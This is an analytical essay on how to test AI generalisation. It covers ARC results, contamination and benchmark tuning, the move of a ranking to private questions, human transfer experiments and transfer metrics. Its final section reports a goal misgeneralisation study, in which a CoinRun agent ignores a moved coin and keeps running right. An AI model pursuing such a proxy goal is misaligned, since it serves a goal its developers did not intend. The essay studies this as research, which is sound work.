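An environment can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who can build what they know into the system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. *System-centric* generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations it hasn't met itself. *Developer-aware* generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met. Thomas Evans's 1960s program ANALOGY, for example, solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. A particular puzzle might have been new to the program, but Evans knew that kind of puzzle and had worked out how to solve it.

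Many tests run a model inside a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, stores its memory and carries out its actions, and a third party may have built that harness. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe one that the company Poetiq built for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original ARC puzzles. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They add that the harnesses of this type they had seen were specific to one domain. Poetiq's engineers already knew the type of puzzle, even if every puzzle was new to Gemini, so a judge should decide in advance whether the test-taker is the model or the model with its harness.

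An environment can also be new in only one respect. Take a simulated game of curling, in which the player slides a heavy stone along the ice and tries to stop it on a target.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Appearance | The stones are green instead of red |
| Layout | The target is further away |
| Rules | Stones bounce off the sides of the rink |
| Goal | The player has to knock another stone off the target |
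| Available actions | The player can sweep the ice to make the stone slide further |

How different an environment looks to the tester is a poor guide to how new it is for the system. A person would hardly notice the green stones, but a program that finds stones by their colour might fail completely. With the new goal, the screen might look exactly the same, and a program that had only learned to stop on the target would keep doing that.

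### Chollet's grades of generalisation

Chollet also grades generalisation by how unfamiliar the situations are. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation doesn't generalise at all, because the game involves no uncertainty for the program or its author. *Local generalisation*, or robustness, means handling new cases from a known range after seeing many examples, as an image classifier does when it labels new photographs of cats and dogs.

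*Broad generalisation*, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing this by having a robot enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Extreme generalisation* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet thought that only people, and possibly some other animals, could do this. He also thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

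He also applies the distinction between system and developer to people, with evolution in the developer's place. Driving is new to someone learning it, and it played no part in the evolution of the human brain.

Outside observers find it hard to tell local from broad generalisation, because the difference depends on what the system's makers foresaw. Suppose engineers train a coffee robot in 100,000 simulated kitchens. The next real kitchen might fall within the range they covered, and the robot's success there would count as local generalisation. If they had used only three kitchens, the same behaviour would be much better evidence of flexibility.

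### A game at each distance

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have a more exact way of describing how much a test differs from training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats a family of environments as a single environment with adjustable settings, called the context. "Zero-shot" means that the system gets no practice in the test environments before it is scored.

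The context $c$ stays fixed for a whole episode, which is one run of the game. *Explore-Go* (2024) treats it as the task the system has to solve, while in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) it stands for physical properties such as gravity and friction, which the system isn't told and has to infer from what happens. Training contexts come from one distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(c)$, and test contexts come from another, $p_{\text{test}}(c)$.

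In the curling game, the context could be the distance to the target, $d$, and the friction of the ice, $\mu$. If the stone slides in a straight line and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), it has to start at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{2\mu g d}$$

Suppose the training games have targets 10 to 30 metres away on fast ice ($\mu = 0.01$), but only 10 to 20 metres away on slow ice ($\mu = 0.02$). The right starting speeds in training then run from 1.4 to 2.8 metres per second. A tester could choose a game at each of three distances:

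| Test game | Relation to the training games | Speed needed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 metres on fast ice | Same range | 1.8 |
| 30 metres on slow ice | New combination of familiar settings | 3.4 |
| 40 metres on fast ice | Beyond the range | 2.8 |

A system that had learned the formula would succeed in all three games. One that copied the speed from its nearest practice shot on the same ice would do well in the first game, but its shots would stop 10 metres short in the other two.

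The labels don't measure difficulty, though. In the new combination, the distance and the ice are both familiar, but the push must be harder than any in training. The 40-metre target is outside the training range but needs the same push as a 20-metre target on slow ice. Real tests often mix the cases. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), following Kirk and colleagues, describes tests that go beyond the training range in one setting but stay within it in another.

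Many tests use only environments from the range the system was trained on. *Explore-Go* draws its training and test tasks from the same distribution, and describes this as a common arrangement that fits several environments in Procgen and Minigrid, two popular collections of computer-generated games. A system that does well on an unseen level from such a collection has shown local generalisation, even if the level looks quite different to a person.

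This account can describe only novelty in the settings that somebody has listed. The list for the three curling games contains only distance and friction, so none of them lets the player sweep the ice. A developer who knows the list can also train a system on wider ranges of those settings. If next year's system practises on targets up to 50 metres away, the 40-metre game will no longer be new to it, even though the test is the same.

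### How a new test becomes familiar

The most obvious way a test can fail to be new is *contamination*, when test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data. For example, someone posts a question and its answer online, and a developer later collects the page along with millions of others.

Developers can also train a system on imitations of a test without seeing the test itself. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, scored 24 per cent on fully private puzzles. Its system had trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, according to Chollet and colleagues. That is a reasonable way to win a competition, and the low score suggests that the private puzzles had not become routine. But the more closely artificial puzzles resemble the private ones, the less new the private ones are to a system trained this way.

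A third problem is that a model may be tuned to a test's format. Chollet and colleagues found a sign that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at greater length, was familiar with ARC's format. Their software gave the model the grids as digits, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each digit stood for. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those digits. Even someone who knew ARC's ten colours would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both matches correctly.

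This is good evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. It is much weaker evidence that this training raised the score, because knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues think familiarity with ARC helps models solve the puzzles, but say they can't measure how much it helps or tell whether the developers intended it.

### A small model with a high score

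A small model can score well on a test when its developers design it around the test's format. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, describes a model with 75 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with billions or even trillions in large language models. The researchers trained it from scratch on ARC data alone. They report that it solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses allowed for each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

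The researchers built much of what they knew about ARC into the design. The model's vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four to mark where rows and grids begin and end. The model is given each cell's row and column, so it doesn't have to learn that grids are two-dimensional. The researchers recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged the training grids without changing the relation between each input and its output. To answer a puzzle, the system solves several altered copies of it and reverses the alterations in the answers. It then discards answers that break a pattern shared by all the worked examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the input and output grids, and ranks the rest.

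This model had trained on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not on the answers that counted towards its score. A person taking the test also studies the examples before answering, so this isn't cheating. But it made the puzzles less new to the model, because its training had already included examples of every rule and it only had to apply each rule to one more grid.

The puzzles were not new to the field, because the whole set is public, including the answers. Researchers can compare designs on such a set and keep the one that scores highest, which may have done so partly by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 designs, each of which would solve 70 per cent of puzzles in the long run. If their luck on a 400-puzzle test is independent, the best will typically score about 74 per cent. An effect of that size couldn't explain most of Cognizant's result, but it is a reason to confirm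 the result on hidden puzzles.

On ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has more complex rules, the model scored only about 17 per cent. Combining eight separately trained copies raised the two scores to about 80 and 22 per cent. Chollet and colleagues report a similar drop for two even smaller systems, CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model. Anthropic's large general model of July 2026 did much better on both sets, scoring 97.5 and 90.4 per cent according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

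| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not disclosed | 97.5% | 90.4% |

These scores don't all come from the same sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little, but large ones matter. Cognizant's model scores slightly below Claude in the ARC-AGI-1 column, and the gap is much larger in the other column. Even that gap understates the difference in breadth, since Claude can also write a program or summarise a letter, while Cognizant's model can't read text because its 14 symbols don't include the alphabet.

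So a model can score well on a test of abstract reasoning with almost no generality. Cognizant acknowledges this and doesn't suggest that small specialised models could replace large ones on every task. The drop to 17 per cent may mean that the model had learned shortcuts suited to simpler puzzles, but it may also reflect the greater difficulty of the new puzzles, since harder puzzles lower most test-takers' scores. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so the puzzles are solvable, but people may still find them harder than the older ones. The small model's success doesn't show that Claude solves the puzzles by similarly narrow means.

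### When a ranking moves to private questions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it began to rely more on hidden questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that version 4.2 of the index had more private test sets "to prevent gaming". Version 4.3 raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 40 to 45 per cent, according to a company post archived by The Code. In version 5, released on 28 October, the private share is 60 per cent, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

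Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell further behind. The best of them trailed the leader by 3 points under version 4.3 and by 12 under version 5, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. Moonshot hadn't yet released Kimi's parameters. The best models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

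IT之家 concludes that the new index removed points which developers had gained by optimising for public questions. That is plausible, but the kinds of questions also changed. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis dropped four tests, including ones on scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, and added three that make up 40 per cent of the index. One, FrontierCode 2.0, requires a model to change real open-source software and awards no points if the change fails any essential check. A model could do worse on the new index because it is worse at this sort of work, whether or not it had seen the old questions.

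The individual results fit this explanation better. If hidden questions were the main reason for the wider gap, we would expect open models to do especially badly on the private tests. But according to IT之家, the gap was most glaring on two of the new tests, HLE-Diamond, where Kimi scored 37 per cent against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 34 per cent against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis marks HLE-Diamond as not private, and its *AI Model Evaluations* does not label Terminal-Bench-Science as private. It does label FrontierCode 2.0 as private, and on that test DeepSeek's model scored 28 per cent, beating Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 25.7.

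A public test can still be unfamiliar if it is recent. Terminal-Bench-Science was at version 0.1, so developers may have had little time to prepare for it, though that doesn't rule out tuning.

A better experiment would use two sets of questions of the same kind and difficulty, one public and one hidden. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent on the public set and 45 on the hidden one, while model B scores 58 and 57. A's larger drop would point to contamination or tuning, because the sets would differ systematically only in secrecy. Artificial Analysis changed secrecy and content together, so its index can't separate their effects.

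### What hidden questions can guarantee

At best, a hidden test guarantees that a system hasn't trained on its questions and answers. Even this is difficult with commercial models such as Claude or Gemini, because testers normally have to send the questions to the company that runs the model. ARC-AGI-2 therefore has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. Chollet and colleagues call one set semi-private and acknowledge a risk of leaks, because its puzzles have passed through companies' systems. They keep the other fully private for final scoring in the competition. A fully private test works only with systems that testers can run on machines they control.

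Secret questions can also be very similar to public ones. In the curling game, hiding that the next target is 17 metres away achieves little if everyone knows that targets lie between 10 and 30 metres. Chollet and colleagues make the same criticism of their own benchmark. They think models can now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones. By overfitting, they mean gaining an advantage on the test that wouldn't carry over elsewhere.

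A more basic difficulty is that a model trained on most public text may already have been trained on the parts of an environment that is new as a whole. Suppose a tester invents a board game in which pieces move like chess knights and capture by surrounding, as in Go, and shows the rules to nobody. The game is new, but the model's training data covers both knight moves and capture by surrounding. The tester could search the web for similar games, but developers rarely publish their full training data, so finding none wouldn't prove that the data contained none.

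People rely on what they already know when they face something new. A chess player, for example, will learn the invented game faster than someone who has never played a board game. Chollet and colleagues therefore seem to draw too sharp a contrast when they argue that the reasoning of current models depends on how well their training covers a subject, while human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in the same way. The clearer difference is in how much material each has learned from. Nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what a large model trained on, so a question that is new to almost every person may be routine for the model.

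Keeping questions hidden also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes or repeating the test. Chollet's own standards for a good test include results that other research groups can reproduce. Publishing a sample helps, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, its private test of office work, but developers also learn the format from it.

The remaining option is to change the format, as ARC Prize did in 2026 when it moved from grid puzzles to the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on the games in July, although that percentage measures something different from the puzzle scores. A new format is most informative the first time a system is tested on it, because developers can build practice games once they know the format. They had known it for several months when GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3 in September.

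## Setting a fair human standard for transfer

Suppose a machine enters an environment that is truly new to it and uses nothing it learned elsewhere. Whether this counts against its generality depends on what people would do in the same position, because a test that most people fail can't mark the human level. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how people carry ideas from one task to another, and people do worse than one might expect.

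### Practice rarely spreads far

Around 1900, many teachers defended Latin and geometry as training for the mind in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether practising one skill improves others. In one experiment, people made one or two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. Before and after this training, they also estimated areas without feedback, including those of other shapes.

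All but one of them improved more on shapes like the practice rectangles than on different shapes. Judging even neighbouring sizes seemed to involve partly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, but 3.1 for an area of 42. Four of the six sets of guesses that the researchers analysed had too many large gaps like this for chance to explain, though any single gap could be luck, with ten guesses at each size.

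Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. The one exception fits this idea, because that person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, which helps with any shape. The experiment had only six subjects, but later work on chess supports their main conclusion.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chessboard to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the position from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, each player placed only about three correctly. The master's memory depended on recognising familiar groups of pieces, such as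 a king behind its pawns. Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, though it is much smaller than their advantage on real positions.

If chess doesn't even improve memory for random chessboards much, it seems unlikely to improve arithmetic. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, 2017) combined the results of many studies of children. Chess lessons appeared to raise scores on school subjects and other mental tests by about 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average child to about the 63rd percentile. The gain was 0.16 for music lessons and, on untrained abilities, 0.12 for working-memory exercises.

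Even these modest gains are doubtful, because they were smaller in better studies. Many studies compared children who took up chess with children who carried on as usual. But children may do better simply because someone has taken an interest in them, so a better design gives the comparison group something equally new to do, such as learning draughts. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer (transfer between subjects with little in common) rarely occurs.

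That is strong evidence that chess doesn't make children cleverer, but weaker evidence about how general people are to begin with. A child may already have a broad ability to learn, which chess uses but doesn't improve. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged a similar limit in their own work. They had measured how well people performed after training, and practice at one task might still help someone learn another faster.

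### The fortress and the tumour

Another kind of experiment tests whether people who have been given the solution to one problem use it on another. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors can't operate on. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

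Before seeing the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all of them have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. Other students read a version in which the general splits up his troops in the same way, but only to put on a parade that the whole country can see. Both groups could look back at their story and were told it might contain hints. A third group read no story.

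| Story read before the puzzle | Complete solution | Complete or partial solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Parade, with a hint to use it | 31% | 49% |
| Attack on the fortress, with a hint to use it | 57% | 76% |

One short story about soldiers made students far more likely to solve a medical problem. The general did the same thing in the parade story, but that story helped less because his reason for doing it had no counterpart in the tumour problem.

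Students could also abstract too much. In an earlier experiment, one student read a story in which the general learns of an unguarded road, and concluded only that the doctor might get new information too. The comparison was accurate but too abstract to help the doctor treat the patient.

The results were much worse without the hint. Pedone (2001) summarises the usual pattern: about 10 per cent of people solve the puzzle without any story, about 30 per cent solve it after reading the fortress story, and roughly another 50 per cent solve it once someone suggests using the story. Some of them would have found the answer anyway. If $p_0$ is the success rate without a story and $p_1$ is the rate with one, the share of the remaining people whom the story helped is

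$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

assuming that it didn't put anyone off the right answer. That gives 22 per cent without the hint and 78 per cent with it. Most people could use the analogy but hadn't noticed it, even though they had read the story only a short time before. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain the reasoning: if a hint improves performance, people must have trouble retrieving the earlier problem by themselves. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped significantly.

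Students who came up with the general's plan themselves often didn't reuse it. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to suggest how the general could take the fortress, then gave them the tumour puzzle and encouraged them to use their earlier ideas. Twenty-two students suggested dividing the army, but only nine of them went on to divide the rays.

People sometimes make such connections unprompted. One of Gick and Holyoak's students said he had solved the puzzle by remembering an advertisement about expensive light bulbs. The company mended a broken filament by aiming lasers at it from several angles, so that no single beam damaged the glass. He had also read the fortress story and could explain how it matched, so it isn't certain which gave him the idea.

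Whether people meet the problem or the solution first may also matter. In the standard experiment, people learn a solution before they know of any problem that needs it. Christensen and Schunn (2005) reversed this order, so that people struggled with problems first and came across related material later. Their performance improved even though nobody told them about the connection. People with an unsolved problem in mind may be better at spotting a solution than the fortress experiments suggest.

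### How far an idea has to travel

The rectangle and fortress experiments both test transfer, but the tasks they give people are very different. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) that researchers had disagreed about far transfer for a century partly because they meant different things by "far". Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing a study, six of which concern how far the setting where people learn something is from the setting where they use it. The table applies these six to the human studies.

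| Dimension | Rectangles to other shapes | Real to random chessboards | Fortress to tumour | Chess lessons to school tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Near | Near | Far | Far |
| Place | Near | Near | Near | Near, if both are at school |
| Time | Near | Near | Near (minutes) | Further (often weeks) |
| Purpose | Near | Near | Near | Far (a game, then a test) |
| Company | Near | Near | Near | Further (an opponent, then alone) |
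| Medium | Near | Near | Near | Further (a board, then paper) |

The fortress experiment is a famous case of distant transfer, though it is distant only in subject matter. In ordinary life, transfer would be more like a doctor reading a military history on holiday and thinking of it in a clinic three years later. That probably happens less often than in the experiment, where 30 per cent of people solved the puzzle without a hint.

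The table's six dimensions describe how far apart two settings are, but not whether both contain the pattern that a skill depends on. The random chessboards are close to the real ones on all six dimensions, yet most of the master's advantage disappears on them.

Barnett and Ceci's other three dimensions describe what people have to transfer. The first is whether they transfer a fixed procedure or a general principle. The second is whether the result is faster work, more accurate work or a different approach. The third is how much they have to remember for themselves. At one end, someone tells them which idea to use and they only have to carry it out. At the other, they have to recall the idea, recognise that it applies and then carry it out. Gick and Holyoak's hint changes how much people have to remember and leaves the rest of the test the same, so it is useful to compare results with and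 without it.

The taxonomy also gives a reason not to treat the average in a meta-analysis as a single size for far transfer, since the average mixes many distances. This objection is weaker against Sala and Gobet's conclusion than against most, because they looked at three separate kinds of training and found smaller effects in the better studies of each.

### What a test of generality should ask for

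People often fail to notice that a solution they know would solve their problem, though students who missed the link between the fortress and the tumour usually needed only a sentence of advice to use it. People can also learn many different tasks from little experience. The club player who needs a few minutes to adjust to capture Go can also learn to drive, follow a recipe from another country, or fill in an unfamiliar tax form.

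A test of human-level generality should require learning from little experience across many different tasks. It shouldn't require a system to notice distant analogies unprompted, because about 70 per cent of people fail to do this in the fortress experiment. A machine that also fails is behaving like a typical student, so its failure is weak evidence that it is narrow.

Unprompted transfer is worth measuring because nobody supplies the hint in real life. An engineer is valuable partly because she remembers a similar fault in a different machine, and some scientific discoveries began when somebody noticed a distant resemblance. But the score should count as evidence about expert or superhuman ability. It is fairer to expect unprompted transfer within a single subject. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use one worked example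 to solve the next, while spontaneous transfer between dissimilar subjects is much rarer. A tester can reasonably expect a machine to reuse last week's spreadsheet formula without a reminder.

A judge can test noticing and using separately by putting a machine through the same conditions as people: the problem alone, the problem after a story, and the problem after a story with a hint. Suppose two machines produce these invented results:

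| | Problem alone | After the story | After the story and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Machine A | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| Machine B | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Machine A uses an analogy as well as people do but is worse at noticing one. Machine B mostly fails to use the story even when the tester points to it. That is a far more serious failure, because most of the students managed it. The two machines would look almost equally bad without the last column.

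The test would need a new problem, because a language model's training data probably includes texts that discuss the tumour problem and the story of the general together, such as the online textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*.

The comparison group matters too. Gick and Holyoak tested undergraduates in psychology classes, who may do better or worse than the adults in a given claim, such as Morris and colleagues' median skilled adult. Participants should see the same text as the machine, with the same hint and the same chance to look back at the story. If the machine can reread everything while people must rely on memory, it has an advantage in the part people find hardest.

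### Is human intelligence general at all?

Some researchers think the human standard is the wrong one because people aren't general either. The best known is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" because "humans are highly specialized". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he suggested replacing it with "advanced machine intelligence".

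LeCun repeated the argument more bluntly in December 2025 on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. He called our sense of being general an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't search through or remember enough moves. He also pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can.

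Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that, in principle, a general architecture with enough time, memory and data could learn anything that a computer can compute. He considers the human brain and today's large AI models approximate examples of such an architecture. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

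LeCun and Hassabis are partly arguing about different things. LeCun means what people can do with the brains and time they have, while Hassabis means what they could do without those limits. At the two positions a second that Schaeffer attributed to Kasparov, a person would need about three years to examine what Deep Blue examined in one second. This is only a lack of time in Hassabis's sense, but in LeCun's it is a good reason to say that people can't play chess like a machine.

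Chess is a poor example for LeCun's purpose, though, because his claim is about breadth and chess shows only that people are worse than machines at one game, which is a matter of depth. On breadth, the example supports Hassabis, since evolution can't have prepared anyone for chess, yet millions of people have learned to play it. Hassabis's argument is also weak, because an ordinary laptop can compute anything in principle too, apart from its finite memory, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Learning is a stronger requirement than computing, and he doesn't show how we could check his claim that brains meet it.

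### Adaptable specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his position into a proposal, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AGI is a poor goal and that researchers should aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

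They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could compute anything given unlimited resources, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. People don't notice this limit because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

The arithmetic supports their claim. If a rule gives a yes-or-no answer based on $n$ yes-or-no facts, there are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules. With only 20 facts, that number has more than 315,000 digits. But almost all of those rules have no pattern, so no learner could do better than memorise the answers one by one, and failing to learn them is not a specifically human limitation. Goldfeder and colleagues also exclude such problems by counting only tasks that have some use, and they leave "use" for others to define.

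They argue for specialists because resources are limited. A system that divides its capacity among many unrelated tasks has less for each one, and training on one task can make it worse at another. They therefore expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than one that folds only proteins. AlphaFold is their main example of what concentrating on one problem can achieve.

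That is plausible when resources are equal, but in practice they often aren't. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 5, a general model, scored far higher than the small model Cognizant built only for ARC puzzles. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that some large models send each query to a specialised part of themselves. A user who sees only the answers couldn't tell such a model from a single generalist, and the difference wouldn't matter when judging breadth.

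The two sides disagree less about what to measure than their insults suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to measuring progress against people. However, a system that can become a specialist in anything people do is general in the ordinary sense of having great breadth. Their standard, "exceed humans at any task humans can do", is also a comparison with people, and checking whether a machine meets it would require measuring how well people do those tasks.

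Their emphasis on learning fits the human evidence better than a demand for spontaneous transfer between subjects would. But a judge needs to say whether learning speed is measured in hours or in amount of experience. A program that plays a million practice games of Go in an afternoon is a fast learner when measured in hours. At an hour a game, a person would have to play nonstop for about 114 years to get that much practice.

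## Measuring transfer between tasks and environments

To measure transfer, a tester trains a system in one set of environments and tests it in another. The tester then compares it with a system that starts the new task from scratch, to see whether the earlier training helped at all, and with one that first trained on something unrelated, to see whether the content of the training mattered.

Suppose the new task is a game about steering a boat down a winding canal. A system that starts from scratch needs 1,000 episodes of practice to reach 80 points. A copy that has already learned a car-racing game needs 400, and a copy that has learned to match coloured tiles needs 450.

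The racing game saved 600 episodes, but the tile game, which involves no steering, saved 550. Only the remaining 50 episodes, about 8 per cent of the saving, can be attributed to racing in particular. Without the tile game for comparison, the tester could have credited the whole saving to what the system had learned about steering. Even the 50 episodes could be luck, so the tester should train several copies of each system. If copies with identical training differ by 100 episodes, a difference of 50 between the games is weak evidence that knowledge of steering carried over.

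The 550 episodes still matter because a system that learns any new game faster after playing any earlier one may have gained a broad ability, which is more relevant to generality than steering is. But it may only have learned to read the screen and find the keys that do something. The tester can check by giving the boat game an unfamiliar display and different controls. If most of the saving disappears, the system had mainly learned the interface.

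### Four measures and their weaknesses

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes several ways to compare learning curves, which plot a system's score against how much it has practiced. For simplicity, each system's score in the boat example rises in a straight line to 80 points and then stays there.

| Earlier training | Score at the start | Episodes to reach 80 | Final score | Average over 1,000 episodes | Transfer ratio |
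|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 40 | – |
| Car racing | 20 | 400 | 80 | 68 | 0.70 |
| Matching tiles | 10 | 450 | 80 | 64 | 0.61 |

The *head start* is the improvement in the score before the system has practised the new task, so it is 20 points for racing. *Time to threshold* is the practice needed to reach a chosen score. *Final performance* is the score once learning has levelled off. The *transfer ratio* uses the area under each learning curve, which is the total score the system collects while it learns:

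$$r = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ is the area for the system with earlier training and $A_{\text{without}}$ is the area for the one that started from scratch.

Each measure can mislead. The head start leaves out learning. Final performance leaves out how fast the player learns, so by that measure none of the training in the boat example would seem to have made any difference. Time to threshold depends on which threshold the tester chooses. With a threshold of 20 points instead of 80, racing saves 250 episodes and tiles save about 186, and the share of the saving that only racing provides rises from 8 to 26 per cent. The transfer ratio depends on how the game awards points. If every player got 40 extra points per episode for taking part, the ratio for racing would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 without anyone playing differently.

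Taylor and Stone therefore recommend using several measures together. They also warn that none of them is suitable for comparing different fields, so a ratio of 0.7 in boat games and one of 0.5 in medical diagnosis wouldn't mean that the boat system transfers better.

The tester also has to decide whether to count the earlier training. If the racing game took 700 episodes to learn, the total is 1,100, compared with 1,000 for training on the boat game from the start, so someone who only wanted a boat player should have skipped the racing game. With ten such games to learn, starting with the racing game would reduce the total from 10,000 episodes to 4,700. People who judge generality usually leave the earlier training out, but they should say so.

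In many experiments, the system can't learn during the test. Researchers then often report the *generalisation gap*, which is the score in the training environments minus the score in new ones.

### More levels, a smaller gap

The experiments from 2018 to 2024 are now outdated as evidence of what AI systems can do, but they are still some of the clearest examples of how to measure transfer.

CoinRun is a simple game in which a character runs from the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so there is no shortage of new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on different numbers of levels, with the same total amount of practice, and then tested them on levels they had never played. The better of their two main network designs produced these results:

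| Levels in training | Solved in training | Solved when new | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

The agent trained on 100 levels was almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. It had probably learned more about the training levels than about running and jumping in general.

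A small gap doesn't always mean that a system performs well. With unlimited levels, the weaker network had a gap of less than one point but solved only about 90 per cent of levels of either kind. A system that failed every level would have no gap, so a tester should report both scores along with the difference.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game to close the gap. In another experiment, the researchers always gave agents the levels in the same order. The agents learned almost nothing that applied to other levels, as the researchers found when they put the levels in random order. Before that, the agents had appeared to be learning the game because they became competent at the first several levels.

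### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that seeks the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that just runs right, and reward can't distinguish the two even over unlimited levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers moved the coin, and the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skill in a new environment but uses it to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

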